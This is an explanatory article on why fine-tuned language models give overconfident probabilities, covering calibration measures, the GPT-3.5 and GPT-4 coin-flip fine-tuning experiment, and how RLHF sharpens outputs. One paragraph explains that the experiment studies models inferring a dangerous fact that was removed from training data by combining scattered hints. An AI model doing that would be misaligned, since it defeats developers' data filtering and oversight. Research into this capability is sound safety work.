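# Why fine-tuned language models overstate probabilities

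## What does it mean for a language model to give a probability?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. To generate a sentence, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The model therefore produces probabilities whenever it runs, even if nobody asks for one. When someone does ask, the model also writes a probability as part of its answer, such as a 30% chance of rain.

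The two kinds of number can differ, and either can be wrong. In 2024, researchers fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on flips of biased coins, and the models then gave a probability of about 0.97 to an outcome whose true rate was 0.8. Explaining that gap requires some vocabulary, a little algebra, and being clear about which probability we mean.

### Three readings of "the model's probability"

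Suppose a model reads a description of a biased coin. It writes "the chance of heads is 0.7" when asked for the probability, but when asked to flip the coin once in each of 100 separate runs, it answers "heads" 95 times. What probability does this model give to heads?

One candidate is the token probability. The network's output layer gives each token a score (a logit), and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, took open models' probabilities for "heads" and "tails" after prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and rescaled the two to sum to 1. If "heads" gets 0.57 and "tails" 0.03, the rescaled probability of heads is 0.57/0.60 = 0.95. This ignores the other 0.40, though some of it may belong to phrases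 that also mean heads. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities are spread over the different ways of expressing a claim, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each can have a low probability.

A second candidate is the sampled frequency, the 95 in 100. Anyone who can send prompts can measure it, without access to the output layer. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) measured it for 101 coins, with rates from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, by running each prompt 100 times. The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about two percentage points over 100 runs when the true frequency is 0.95.

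If the model answers immediately and the software samples from its probabilities unaltered, the sampled frequency converges on the token probability. The two differ when the model writes out some reasoning first because, as Xiao and colleagues note, the token probability then depends on that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning favors heads in 60 of 100 runs and tails in the other 40, and that "heads" then gets a token probability of 0.99 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. The sampled frequency of "heads" will be about 0.60, but no run will have a token probability near that.

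The 0.7 that the model wrote is its verbalised probability. The term comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to attach percentages to its answers to arithmetic questions. A written number is itself a string of tokens, and it can be coarse. Lin and colleagues' results suggested that the trained model wrote only percentages that had appeared in its training examples.

The mismatch in the example occurs in real models. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models a coin's bias and found that the probabilities the models wrote were close to it, while their token probabilities were far off.

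Whether the mismatch is an error depends on the request. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a model asked to predict a coin flip should always pick the likelier side. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always answering "heads" is right 70% of the time, while answering "heads" in 70% of runs is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. In their view, much of what researchers call miscalibration is a category error, in which researchers mistake a model's best guess for an estimate of the probability. This seems right when the prompt asks for a guess. The argument is weaker when the prompt asks for a simulated flip, or when the training data are flips, because the target is then the coin's rate.

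None of the three quantities has to be what the model "really thinks". *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that language models may plausibly have degrees of belief but that the evidence is inconclusive, and that the usual measurements might not track such beliefs even if they exist. All three quantities can be measured whether or not models have degrees of belief.

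### Chance in the world and correctness of an answer

A probability can describe a chance event or the correctness of an answer. When a coin has a 0.7 probability of landing heads, further study of the coin won't settle the next flip. A model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is about whether its own answer is correct, which more knowledge would help settle. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes the corresponding division in statistics between data uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness or ambiguity, and model uncertainty, which more training data can usually reduce.

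Each of the three readings can serve either purpose. The film example is Keeling and Street's. The "True" method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which had models propose an answer and then judge it.

| | A chance event | Correctness of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of "heads" after a prompt about a flip | Probability of "True" after a prompt asking whether the proposed answer is true |
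| Sampled frequency | "Heads" in 95 of 100 runs | "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 runs |
| Verbalised probability | "The chance of heads is 0.7" | "I am 75% sure it was Fincher" |

The bottom-right entry is verbalised confidence. The middle row requires the most careful reading, because the same count of 95 in 100 means a simulated rate in one column and confidence in a fact in the other.

A model can succeed in one column and fail in the other. It could correctly write 0.7 for the coin but claim 99% confidence in sums that it gets right 60% of the time. Another model could judge its own sums perfectly and still answer "heads" in 95 runs of 100. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes probabilistic miscalibration, where samples fail to match a specified distribution, from semantic miscalibration, where confidence fails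 to match correctness.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match the rates at which things happen. As Ulmer and colleagues describe it, predictions made with a confidence of 0.45 should be right 45 times in 100. For a coin with a known rate p of heads, a researcher can check whether the model's probability q equals p. A single answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so the researcher has to pool many answers and compare their average confidence with the share that are correct.

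Four measures recur in this literature. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually occurred. For a coin that lands heads at rate p, its expected value is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

With p = 0.8, a model at q = 0.8 has a loss of 0.500.
At q = 0.97 the loss is 0.726.

The Brier score is the average of the squared error (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Its expected value for the coin is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

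At q = 0.8 that comes to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.160.
At q = 0.97 it comes to 0.189.

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With two outcomes, it is |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities the two distributions give to the same outcome.

The total variation distance between rates of 0.8 and 0.97 is ½(0.17 + 0.17) = 0.17. For the model that stated a probability of 0.7 but whose flips had a rate of 0.95, the distance between the two is 0.25.

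Set beside a model that treats the coin as fair, the figures show that the choice of measure matters.

| Model's q (true rate 0.8) | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.726 | 0.189 | 0.17 |

The model that gives heads a probability of 0.97 does worse on cross-entropy than one that has learned nothing about the coin, though it does better on the other two measures. Cross-entropy uses a logarithm, which heavily penalizes the model for giving tails a probability of only 0.03 when tails comes up on one flip in five.

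The remaining measure, expected calibration error (ECE), applies to pooled predictions. It sorts them into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 35 right, then gives another 50 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 30 right. Its accuracy is 0.70 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. The groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.10.

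Kadavath and colleagues calculate expected calibration error (ECE) using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. ECE is easy to read but also easy to do well on. A model that put 0.65 on all hundred answers would have an ECE of zero, because 65 of them are right, even though its probabilities would no longer separate the better group from the worse.

### Why cross-entropy rewards the true rate

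Cross-entropy and the Brier score lack that weakness because they are proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines the term for scores where lower is better. If outcomes follow a distribution Q, a rule is proper when no forecast has a lower expected score than Q, and strictly proper when every other forecast has a higher expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) says that such rules encourage a forecaster to be honest.

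Many reasonable-looking scores are improper. For the 0.8 coin, absolute error, |q − y|, has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1, so training on it would push a model to certainty.

For cross-entropy, differentiate L with respect to q:

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / [q(1 − q)].

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p, zero at q = p, and positive above it. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at the coin's true rate. A model whose q has risen to 0.97 can lower its expected loss by moving q back toward p. Its loss exceeds the minimum by 0.726 − 0.500 ≈ 0.225. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

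The proof covers only expected loss, but a real training set is finite. If 83 of its 100 flips are heads, the loss on those flips is lowest at 0.83. A large enough network may also memorise individual examples. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) discusses the apparent paradox that networks trained on cross-entropy are so often overconfident. It gives this kind of overfitting as one possible reason, but adds that recent theory suggests a more complicated picture. A model trained with this loss can therefore learn a bias of 0.97, but something other than the formula has to explain why.

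### How developers train the models

The developer first pretrains the network on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss on each next token. This produces a base model, which continues text in the way its training data would. By the argument above, the ideal base model's token probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. These word frequencies can differ from the frequencies of events. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

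In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, but the data changes, and so does the distribution the model should match. Training on a set of coin flips should teach the model how often the coin lands heads, but a set of helpful answers contains many best guesses and few random draws.

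Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a different objective. People compare answers from the model, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers they prefer. The language model then generates answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In the standard form the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

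where the reference model is the one that RLHF started from and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. For a model that has moved from 0.8 to 0.97 on a two-way choice, the divergence is about 0.13, so the penalty is 0.13β. (KL divergence is not symmetric, which is why this differs from the 0.225 above.) The reward attaches to single answers and never to a distribution over them. If "heads" earned 1.0 and "tails" 0.9, the highest average reward would come from answering "heads" every time, and only the penalty holds the model back from that. How far it holds the model back is a matter of working out the optimum, which a later section does.

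### Temperature, log odds and mode collapse

Sharpening is any change that makes likely outcomes more likely and unlikely outcomes less likely. Probabilities are an awkward scale for measuring it, because a probability of 0.97 can rise by only 0.03. The log odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), have no upper limit. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, 0.8 has log odds of 1.39, and 0.97 has log odds of 3.48.

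On that scale the commonest form of sharpening is a multiplication. Temperature, T, is a number that divides every score before softmax. If "heads" has score a and "tails" score b, then

q/(1 − q) = e^(a/T) / e^(b/T) = e^((a − b)/T), so ln(q/(1 − q)) = (a − b)/T.

At T = 1 the log odds are a − b. Any other temperature multiplies them by 1/T. Lowering T to 0.5 doubles them, which raises a probability of 0.8 to 0.94. Lowering it to 0.4 multiplies them by 2.5, which raises 0.8 to 0.97. This temperature raises a 0.6 coin only to 0.73 and leaves a fair coin at 0.5, because a fair coin's log odds are zero.

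Temperature never changes which outcome ranks first, as Mattei and Loureiro stress. As T falls towards zero, all the probability gathers on the top outcome, and as T grows, the distribution flattens towards uniform. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that fitting the temperature was often the most effective way to correct overconfident networks. Users know temperature as a setting that makes a chatbot's text more or less random. But when researchers say that training "lowered the temperature" of a model, they mean that training changed the scores as dividing them by a number below 1 would, while the temperature setting stayed at 1.

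Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers where many were plausible. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama-2-13B-chat, a model from Meta, put over 60% of its probability on "5" when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. Changing the temperature leaves ten equal probabilities equal, so some preference for 5 must have come from elsewhere. That preference could have been small, because a temperature of 0.1 turns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 into 0.88 and 0.12.

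Sharpening acts on the next token, so it affects the three readings differently. When the next token is the coin flip itself, T = 0.4 raises a probability of 0.8 to 0.97, both in the output layer and in repeated runs. When the model is writing out its estimate, and gives 0.8 to the text "0.7" and 0.2 to the text "0.6", the same change raises the probability of writing "0.7" to 0.97. The model then writes "0.7" more consistently, but the estimate it states is still 0.7.

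## What happened when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were fine-tuned on biased coins?

The coin result comes from an appendix to *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly about inductive out-of-context reasoning. This is a language model's ability to infer a hidden fact from many training examples, none of which states it, and to use the fact later without those examples in its prompt. *Connecting the Dots* measures this ability because a developer who removes a dangerous fact from the training data may leave hints behind, and a model that combined the hints would learn the fact even though human overseers could not find it written in the data.

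In one of its five tasks, the paper fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337", then asked which real city each name stood for. The models gave the right city 56% of the time on average. In the Coins task, the hidden fact is a rate, which a model can only learn by pooling many flips. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) suggests that in inductive tasks like these, some of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

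### Four coins and 6,000 flips

The coins had the uninformative names KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. In each training run, two were fair, one was biased towards heads and one was equally biased towards tails. The bias was 0.7 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half. Which name went with which bias also varied, because the models might already have associated one of the names with heads or tails.

Each training example is a short piece of Python code followed by its output. The simplest form imports KLS from a fictional package and prints the result of one flip, which is H or T. Some of the 15 forms output something other than a side of the coin. One defines a function that returns "success" if the flip matches a bet on heads and "fail" if it doesn't. Another checks whether the coin landed tails, so heads corresponds to "No". A model that learned only to write H more often after "KLS" would fit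 just some of the forms.

Fifteen forms, four coins and two outcomes make 120 distinct rows. The full training set repeats these rows to reach 6,000, and the number of repetitions encodes each coin's bias. Each coin has 1,500 rows, or 100 for each form. If a coin's rate of heads is 0.8, each form appears 80 times with heads and 20 times with tails.

This design rules out some ordinary sources of overconfidence. A small random sample can overstate a coin's bias by chance, but here the row counts match the intended rates. Memorising the data wouldn't produce the error either, because each of the 60 prompts has two possible answers. Even for a model that had memorised the training set, loss on the prompts about a 0.8 coin would be lowest at exactly 80:20.

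The researchers trained the models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, applying the loss only to the answers. They ran four passes through the data (epochs), each taking 1,500 steps at a batch size of 4, and left the service's learning-rate multiplier at 1. They fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and 8 copies of GPT-4. As a comparison, they put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt without fine-tuning it, which essentially failed on the Coins task.

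### The biases the models learned

Treutlein and colleagues tested what the models had learned by measuring the probability each model gave to each answer on the 15 training forms. They then averaged the probabilities of all answers with the same true rate.

| True rate of the answer | Average learned bias |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |

The error was consistent across models. For a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads, every model put the probability above 0.9.

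Some of the table's five rows repeat information in others. In a run with a bias of 0.8, the answers with a true rate of 0.8 are heads for one coin and tails for another, and the answers with a true rate of 0.2 are the opposite sides of the same two coins. The two averages must therefore add up to 1, apart from any probability the model gives to irrelevant text, so the 0.03 follows from the 0.97. The 0.17 and 0.82 are related in the same way, and rounding could account for the missing 0.01.

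The row for fair coins is even less informative. Heads and tails both have a true rate of 0.5, so both enter the average. If the model gives heads a probability of q, the average is

(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 0.5,

whatever q is. A model that gave heads a probability of 0.95 on every flip of a fair coin would also appear in the table at 0.5. The figure follows from the averaging and shows nothing about whether the models were calibrated on fair coins. The authors' overall training score, which is based on total variation distance, would register such an error, but it averages over all four coins and so doesn't isolate the fair ones.

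Another of the paper's tasks, Mixture of Functions, provides somewhat better evidence on even odds. Each training document uses one of two functions, chosen at random, and the model must predict the first output before it can tell which function applies, so the ideal prediction is 50:50. The score for this output measures the distance from 50:50 separately for each prompt, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. According to Treutlein and colleagues, GPT-3.5 learned the training distribution almost perfectly, although that judgment also covers later outputs, which are easier to predict because the first output reveals the function. The same fine-tuning service could apparently teach a model an even split. This is compatible with some general sharpening of the uneven coins, because sharpening by temperature would leave an even split unchanged.

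However, no single temperature fits both uneven biases. Moving from 0.8 to 0.97 multiplies the log odds by about 2.5, while moving from 0.7 to 0.82 multiplies them by about 1.8. A temperature low enough to turn 0.8 into 0.97 would turn 0.7 into 0.89, rather than the observed 0.82.

### What the error cost in training loss

Treutlein and colleagues expected the models to converge on the true rates, because those rates minimize the cross-entropy loss. They don't report the loss for each coin, so the table below gives a separate calculation based on the average learned biases. It adds the 0.7 coin to the earlier figures for a 0.8 coin. Values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

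| Probability given to the likelier side | Loss on a 0.7 coin | Loss on a 0.8 coin |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| 50:50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| The learned bias (0.82 or 0.97) | 0.653 | 0.726 |

On the 0.8 coin, the extra loss comes entirely from flips that land on the less likely side. On those flips, a model that gives the likelier side a probability of 0.97 has a loss of 3.51 nats, compared with 1.61 for a model that gives it the true probability of 0.8. When the likelier side comes up, the losses are 0.03 and 0.22 nats. The model at 0.97 therefore has a loss 0.19 nats lower on an average of four flips out of five, and 1.90 nats higher on the fifth.

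The average learned bias is close to the break-even probability of about 0.964, above which the loss is worse than guessing. Even if the average was rounded up from 0.965, the loss would be 0.699, still slightly worse than guessing. Variation between models and prompts increases the average loss, because the loss rises more steeply as the probability approaches 1. For example, if half the answers were 0.95 and half were 0.99, the average loss would be 0.785. Some individual models may have done better than guessing, since the loss at 0.95 is 0.640.

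The 0.7 coin is a milder case. Moving from a 50:50 guess to the true rate would lower the loss by 0.082 nats. The learned bias of 0.82 overshoots the true rate but still achieves about half of that reduction.

The overshoot is strange because ordinary cross-entropy training should have pulled the probabilities back towards the correct value. Before training, the coin names presumably carried no information about bias, so any initial lean towards heads should have been about the same for the heads-biased coin and the tails-biased coin. For at least one of them, the probability of the likelier side should therefore have started at about 0.5 or lower. After training with a bias of 0.8, that probability averaged 0.97 over the two coins. Neither coin's average can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.94. The probability for at least one coin must therefore have risen well past 0.8 during training.

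### What the models wrote about the coins

The learned biases are probabilities for the outcome of a simulated flip. The paper focused more on whether the models could describe the coins, which it measured with six tests that never appeared in the training data. Two tests covered the size of the bias, three covered its direction, and one covered whether there was a bias at all.

| Test | What the model has to know | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
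|---|---|---|---|
| "0.7 or 0.8" | Size of the bias | Above baseline but low | Above baseline but low |
| Free-form code | Size of the bias | Above baseline but low | Above baseline but low |
| More or less likely to land heads | Direction | Above baseline | Very good |
| Make a bet | Direction | Above baseline | Very good |
| Choose a coin that will land heads (or tails) | Direction | Above baseline | Very good |
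| Is it biased? | Existence of a bias | Failed | Very good |

In the "0.7 or 0.8" test, the prompt said that someone had flipped the coin KLS 100 times and asked which was more likely, 70 heads or 80 heads. The model had to answer X or Y. The test covered both heads and tails, with the options in both orders. The score was the average probability the model gave the correct option, with a baseline of 0.5. This measures the token probability for a statement about the coin, since the model never writes a number itself.

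Every model gave more probability to 80, including those trained on coins with a bias of 0.7. This explains the low scores. If the models trained on 0.8 gave the "80" option a probability of 0.8, and those trained on 0.7 gave it 0.7, the average score would be (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

But the models trained on 0.8 had the stronger preference. From the strength of the preference, Treutlein and colleagues could correctly tell which bias a model had trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. If the preferences were unrelated to the training data, the eight GPT-4 models, four trained on each bias, would all be sorted correctly only once in 70 tries, and the GPT-3.5 result would be much rarer. The models' answers to a new kind of question therefore reflected some information about the strength of the bias, as well as its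 direction.

An observer who counts heads needs 122 independent flips to tell whether a coin's rate is 0.7 or 0.8 and be right at least 90% of the time, and 200 flips to be right 95% of the time. This assumes that the two rates are equally likely and that the observer picks 0.8 if the count reaches the best possible threshold. No training example contains more than one flip, so a model that can tell the two rates apart must have combined information from many examples.

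Every model preferred 80, but this result is hard to interpret. The models trained on a 0.7 coin had learned a bias of about 0.82, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.7, so a model that accurately described its learned bias would choose 80 whichever coin it had trained on. A model that could identify only the direction of the bias would also choose 80 if it favored the larger number for an unrelated reason.

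The free-form test comes closer to a verbalised probability. The prompt showed the code for a general coin class, with an attribute called "heads" for the probability of heads, and asked the model to write the class for a particular coin. Each model gave 100 answers at a temperature of 1, and an answer counted as correct if the number was within 0.1 of the true rate. This prompt seemed to work slightly better than the many other wordings that were tried, such as asking for the probability directly, but both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still scored low.

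The bet shows how a model can do well without knowing the size of the bias. The model could stake either 25 or 75 on heads, and would win the stake if the coin landed heads and lose it otherwise. The expected profit from a stake s on a coin with a heads rate p is

s × (2p − 1).

For a 0.8 coin, staking 75 has an expected profit of 45, and staking 25 has an expected profit of 15. The larger stake has the higher expected profit for any rate above 0.5, so a model that estimated the rate at 0.97 would make the same bet as one that estimated it at 0.8 or 0.51. The bet can therefore show that a model has learned the direction of the bias, but not whether it overestimates the rate. The same is true of the test in which the model chooses which of the four coins to use to get heads.

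For the "is it biased?" test, Treutlein and colleagues compared the probability of the answer "biased" for the biased coins with its probability for the fair coins, so a model that called every coin biased would gain nothing. GPT-4 did very well, and GPT-3.5 failed. The researchers attribute part of the gap to GPT-4's better general reasoning. GPT-4 did not fit the coin flips any better than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 may also have failed because it had learned a spurious bias even for the fair coins, which the averaged figure of 0.5 would have hidden.

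### Scoring the answers against the learned biases

The models may have scored low on the two questions about size because they couldn't report the probabilities they had learned, or because they reported them well but those probabilities were wrong. To distinguish these explanations, Treutlein and colleagues recalculated the scores using the learned biases as the correct answers. The target became 0.97 for a coin with a true rate of 0.8, and 0.82 for a coin with a true rate of 0.7.

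If the models were faithfully describing inflated beliefs, their scores should have risen. The score on the multiple-choice question didn't change. On the free-form test, GPT-4's score rose, but GPT-3.5's fell. The authors call the results inconclusive.

The free-form scoring may also have been too coarse to settle the question. With a tolerance of 0.1, the original scoring accepts answers from 0.7 to 0.9 for the 0.8 coin, while the new scoring accepts 0.87 and above. For the 0.7 coin, the ranges are 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.72 to 0.92, so an answer of 0.75 is correct under both. The fair coins make up a third of the score, and their target is 0.5 under both scorings.

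GPT-4's improvement is what we would expect if its written numbers were closer to the inflated biases than to the true rates. This is weak evidence, because it comes from eight models and GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The models gave exaggerated probabilities to simulated flips and could answer some questions about the coins, but the experiment doesn't show that they put those exaggerated probabilities into words.

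### Two guesses about the cause

Treutlein and colleagues write plainly that they don't know why the models learned too strong a bias, and offer two possible explanations.

The first possible explanation is RLHF. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already chat models when the authors fine-tuned them. They take it as known that RLHF causes mode collapse, meaning that a model's probabilities "no longer reflect the probabilities from the training set". They suggest that the same mechanism may have produced the stronger bias here.

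The authors' other guess concerns OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which takes users' examples and returns a model without showing them the exact procedure. They think it "not impossible" that the service contains some secret logic that improves performance in the average case but has an unexpected side effect on coins. They offer no evidence for either guess, and they didn't run the experiment on a model whose training they could inspect.

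### The missing replication

If researchers repeated the Coins experiment on a model with downloadable weights, they would control every step of the fine-tuning, which would remove one unknown. No such replication seems to have been published. Treutlein and colleagues tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3, but only on a task about the parity of hidden binary variables, which involves no chance.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B, but not the coin task. It found that fine-tuning often amounted to adding a nearly constant vector to the network's internal activations, which steered the model towards a concept it already represented. If coins work in the same way, this could explain how a model trained only on flips can place a sensible bet. It wouldn't explain the 0.97, because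 training also determines the size of the vector, and minimising the loss should lead to a size that gives 0.8.

Other researchers got better results by fine-tuning open chat models to produce random outputs. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, using the random-number task on which Llama 2 had favoured 5. They trained with a cross-entropy loss that weighted each possible answer by its target probability. Training raised the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how evenly they are spread, from between 1.07 and 1.88 to between 2.28 and 2.30. A perfectly even spread over ten numbers has an entropy of 2.30.

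That study differs from Coins in two important ways. Its loss used the whole target distribution at once, whereas each coin example contains a single outcome. Its target for the numbers was also uniform, so a tendency to exaggerate uneven probabilities might not show up.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in part of *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 12 instruction-trained open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families. A typical prompt named a probability distribution, gave its parameters and asked for one random number. In one version of the method, each training answer was a single draw from that distribution, and the loss was ordinary cross-entropy, as it presumably was for Coins. They drew 16 new answers per prompt in each of two epochs.

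The researchers then tested the models on 12 families of distributions kept out of training, including the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a biased coin flip. The main measure was the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far samples would have to move on average to match the target distribution. Across the 12 models, fine-tuning typically cut this distance by a factor of two to four. The main drawback was worse arithmetic reasoning in many of the models.

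Training a chat model on single random outcomes therefore doesn't have to make its probabilities more extreme. But Baldelli and colleagues stated the distribution in the prompt, so the model could learn how to sample from stated distributions in general. The prompts about KLS didn't state a rate, so a model could learn the rate only from how often each answer appeared during training.

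## How can RLHF sharpen a model's probabilities?

The RLHF explanation of the Coins result assumes that RLHF makes a model's probabilities more extreme. Several mechanisms could do that, and most would operate even if training went as the developer intended. To compare them, suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the reference model gives "heads" a token probability of 0.8. How far RLHF moves that probability depends on the rewards and on β, the weight of the KL penalty.

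### Rewarding correct guesses

Suppose the developer asks the model to predict each flip, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers "heads" with probability q earns an average reward of

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

Always answering "heads" earns 0.80, while matching the coin's rate earns only 0.68. The average reward keeps rising until q reaches 1.

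The main difference from cross-entropy loss is that the slope here is 0.6 everywhere, while the slope of cross-entropy loss changes sign at the true rate. As a result, training keeps pushing the probability up past 0.8. For a coin with a 51% chance of heads, the slope is only 0.02, but the best policy is still to answer "heads" every time.

The same holds when the reward comes from human preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of labellers prefer one response to another. Even if the reward model captures this split perfectly, a language model that only maximises reward will always produce the majority's choice.

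### How far the KL penalty holds the model back

RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, so the optimum isn't complete certainty. Let r_H and r_T be the average rewards for "heads" and "tails". The developer then maximises

q r_H + (1 − q) r_T − β [q ln(q/0.8) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.2)].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(0.8/0.2) + (r_H − r_T)/β.

The left side is the log odds of heads after training, and the first term on the right is the log odds before training. At the optimum, RLHF has added the reward gap divided by β to the log odds.

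With any number of possible answers, the optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for answer y, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, combine the reward and the penalty into one sum:

average reward − penalty = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator inside the logarithm is Z times π*(y), so the whole expression equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

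The table applies this to the coin. In the middle column, "heads" earns 1.0 and "tails" earns 0.9. In the right-hand column, the developer rewards correct guesses, so "heads" earns 0.8 on average and "tails" earns 0.2.

| β | Probability of heads, reward gap 0.1 | Probability of heads, reward gap 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.816 | 0.879 |
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.99999 | Almost exactly 1 |

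*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal model does too, because the exponential is never zero. This is true, but it rules out only complete collapse, since a model that answers "tails" once in 100,000 flips still gives it a non-zero probability.

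Adding to the log odds is different from lowering the temperature, which multiplies them. Suppose raters simply like the word "heads", and the reward gap is large enough to add 1.39 to its log odds. This raises the probability of heads from 0.8 to 0.94 for one coin, but from 0.2 to 0.5 for another, which makes the second coin's probabilities less extreme. To sharpen the probabilities for both coins, the reward has to favour whichever side is already more likely, as a reward for correct guesses does.

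### How a majority preference becomes near-certainty

To turn raters' comparisons into rewards, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)).

The reward gap between two answers is therefore the log odds of the preference. Suppose raters see how a flip landed and prefer the answer that was right. They prefer "heads" 80% of the time, so the reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. At the optimum,

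log odds after training = log odds in the reference model + (log odds of the preference)/β.

At β = 1, the log-odds are 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77, or a probability of 0.94. The reference model and the raters both had the correct odds for the coin, 4:1, but the optimum multiplies them to get 16:1.

Xiao, Li and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. At β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' preferences only if the reference model was evenly split. In their hypothetical example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but a language model expresses a 90% to 10% preference. A reference model that gave apples a probability of 0.8 would produce this result, since 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90.

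Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, where the trained model barely reflects the minority's preference. It occurs when the reference model already gives nearly all the probability to one of two answers, because the reward then has little effect. To see how common this is, they generated pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference probabilities within a pair were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities and tends to shrink as tokens are added. That explanation wouldn't apply to one-token answers such as "H" and "T".

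A smaller β causes amplification even when the reference model gives two answers equal probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the preference odds to the tenth power, so if 80% of raters prefer one answer, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability of 99.9999%. If only 51% prefer it, the probability is only 60% at β = 0.1 but 98% at β = 0.01.

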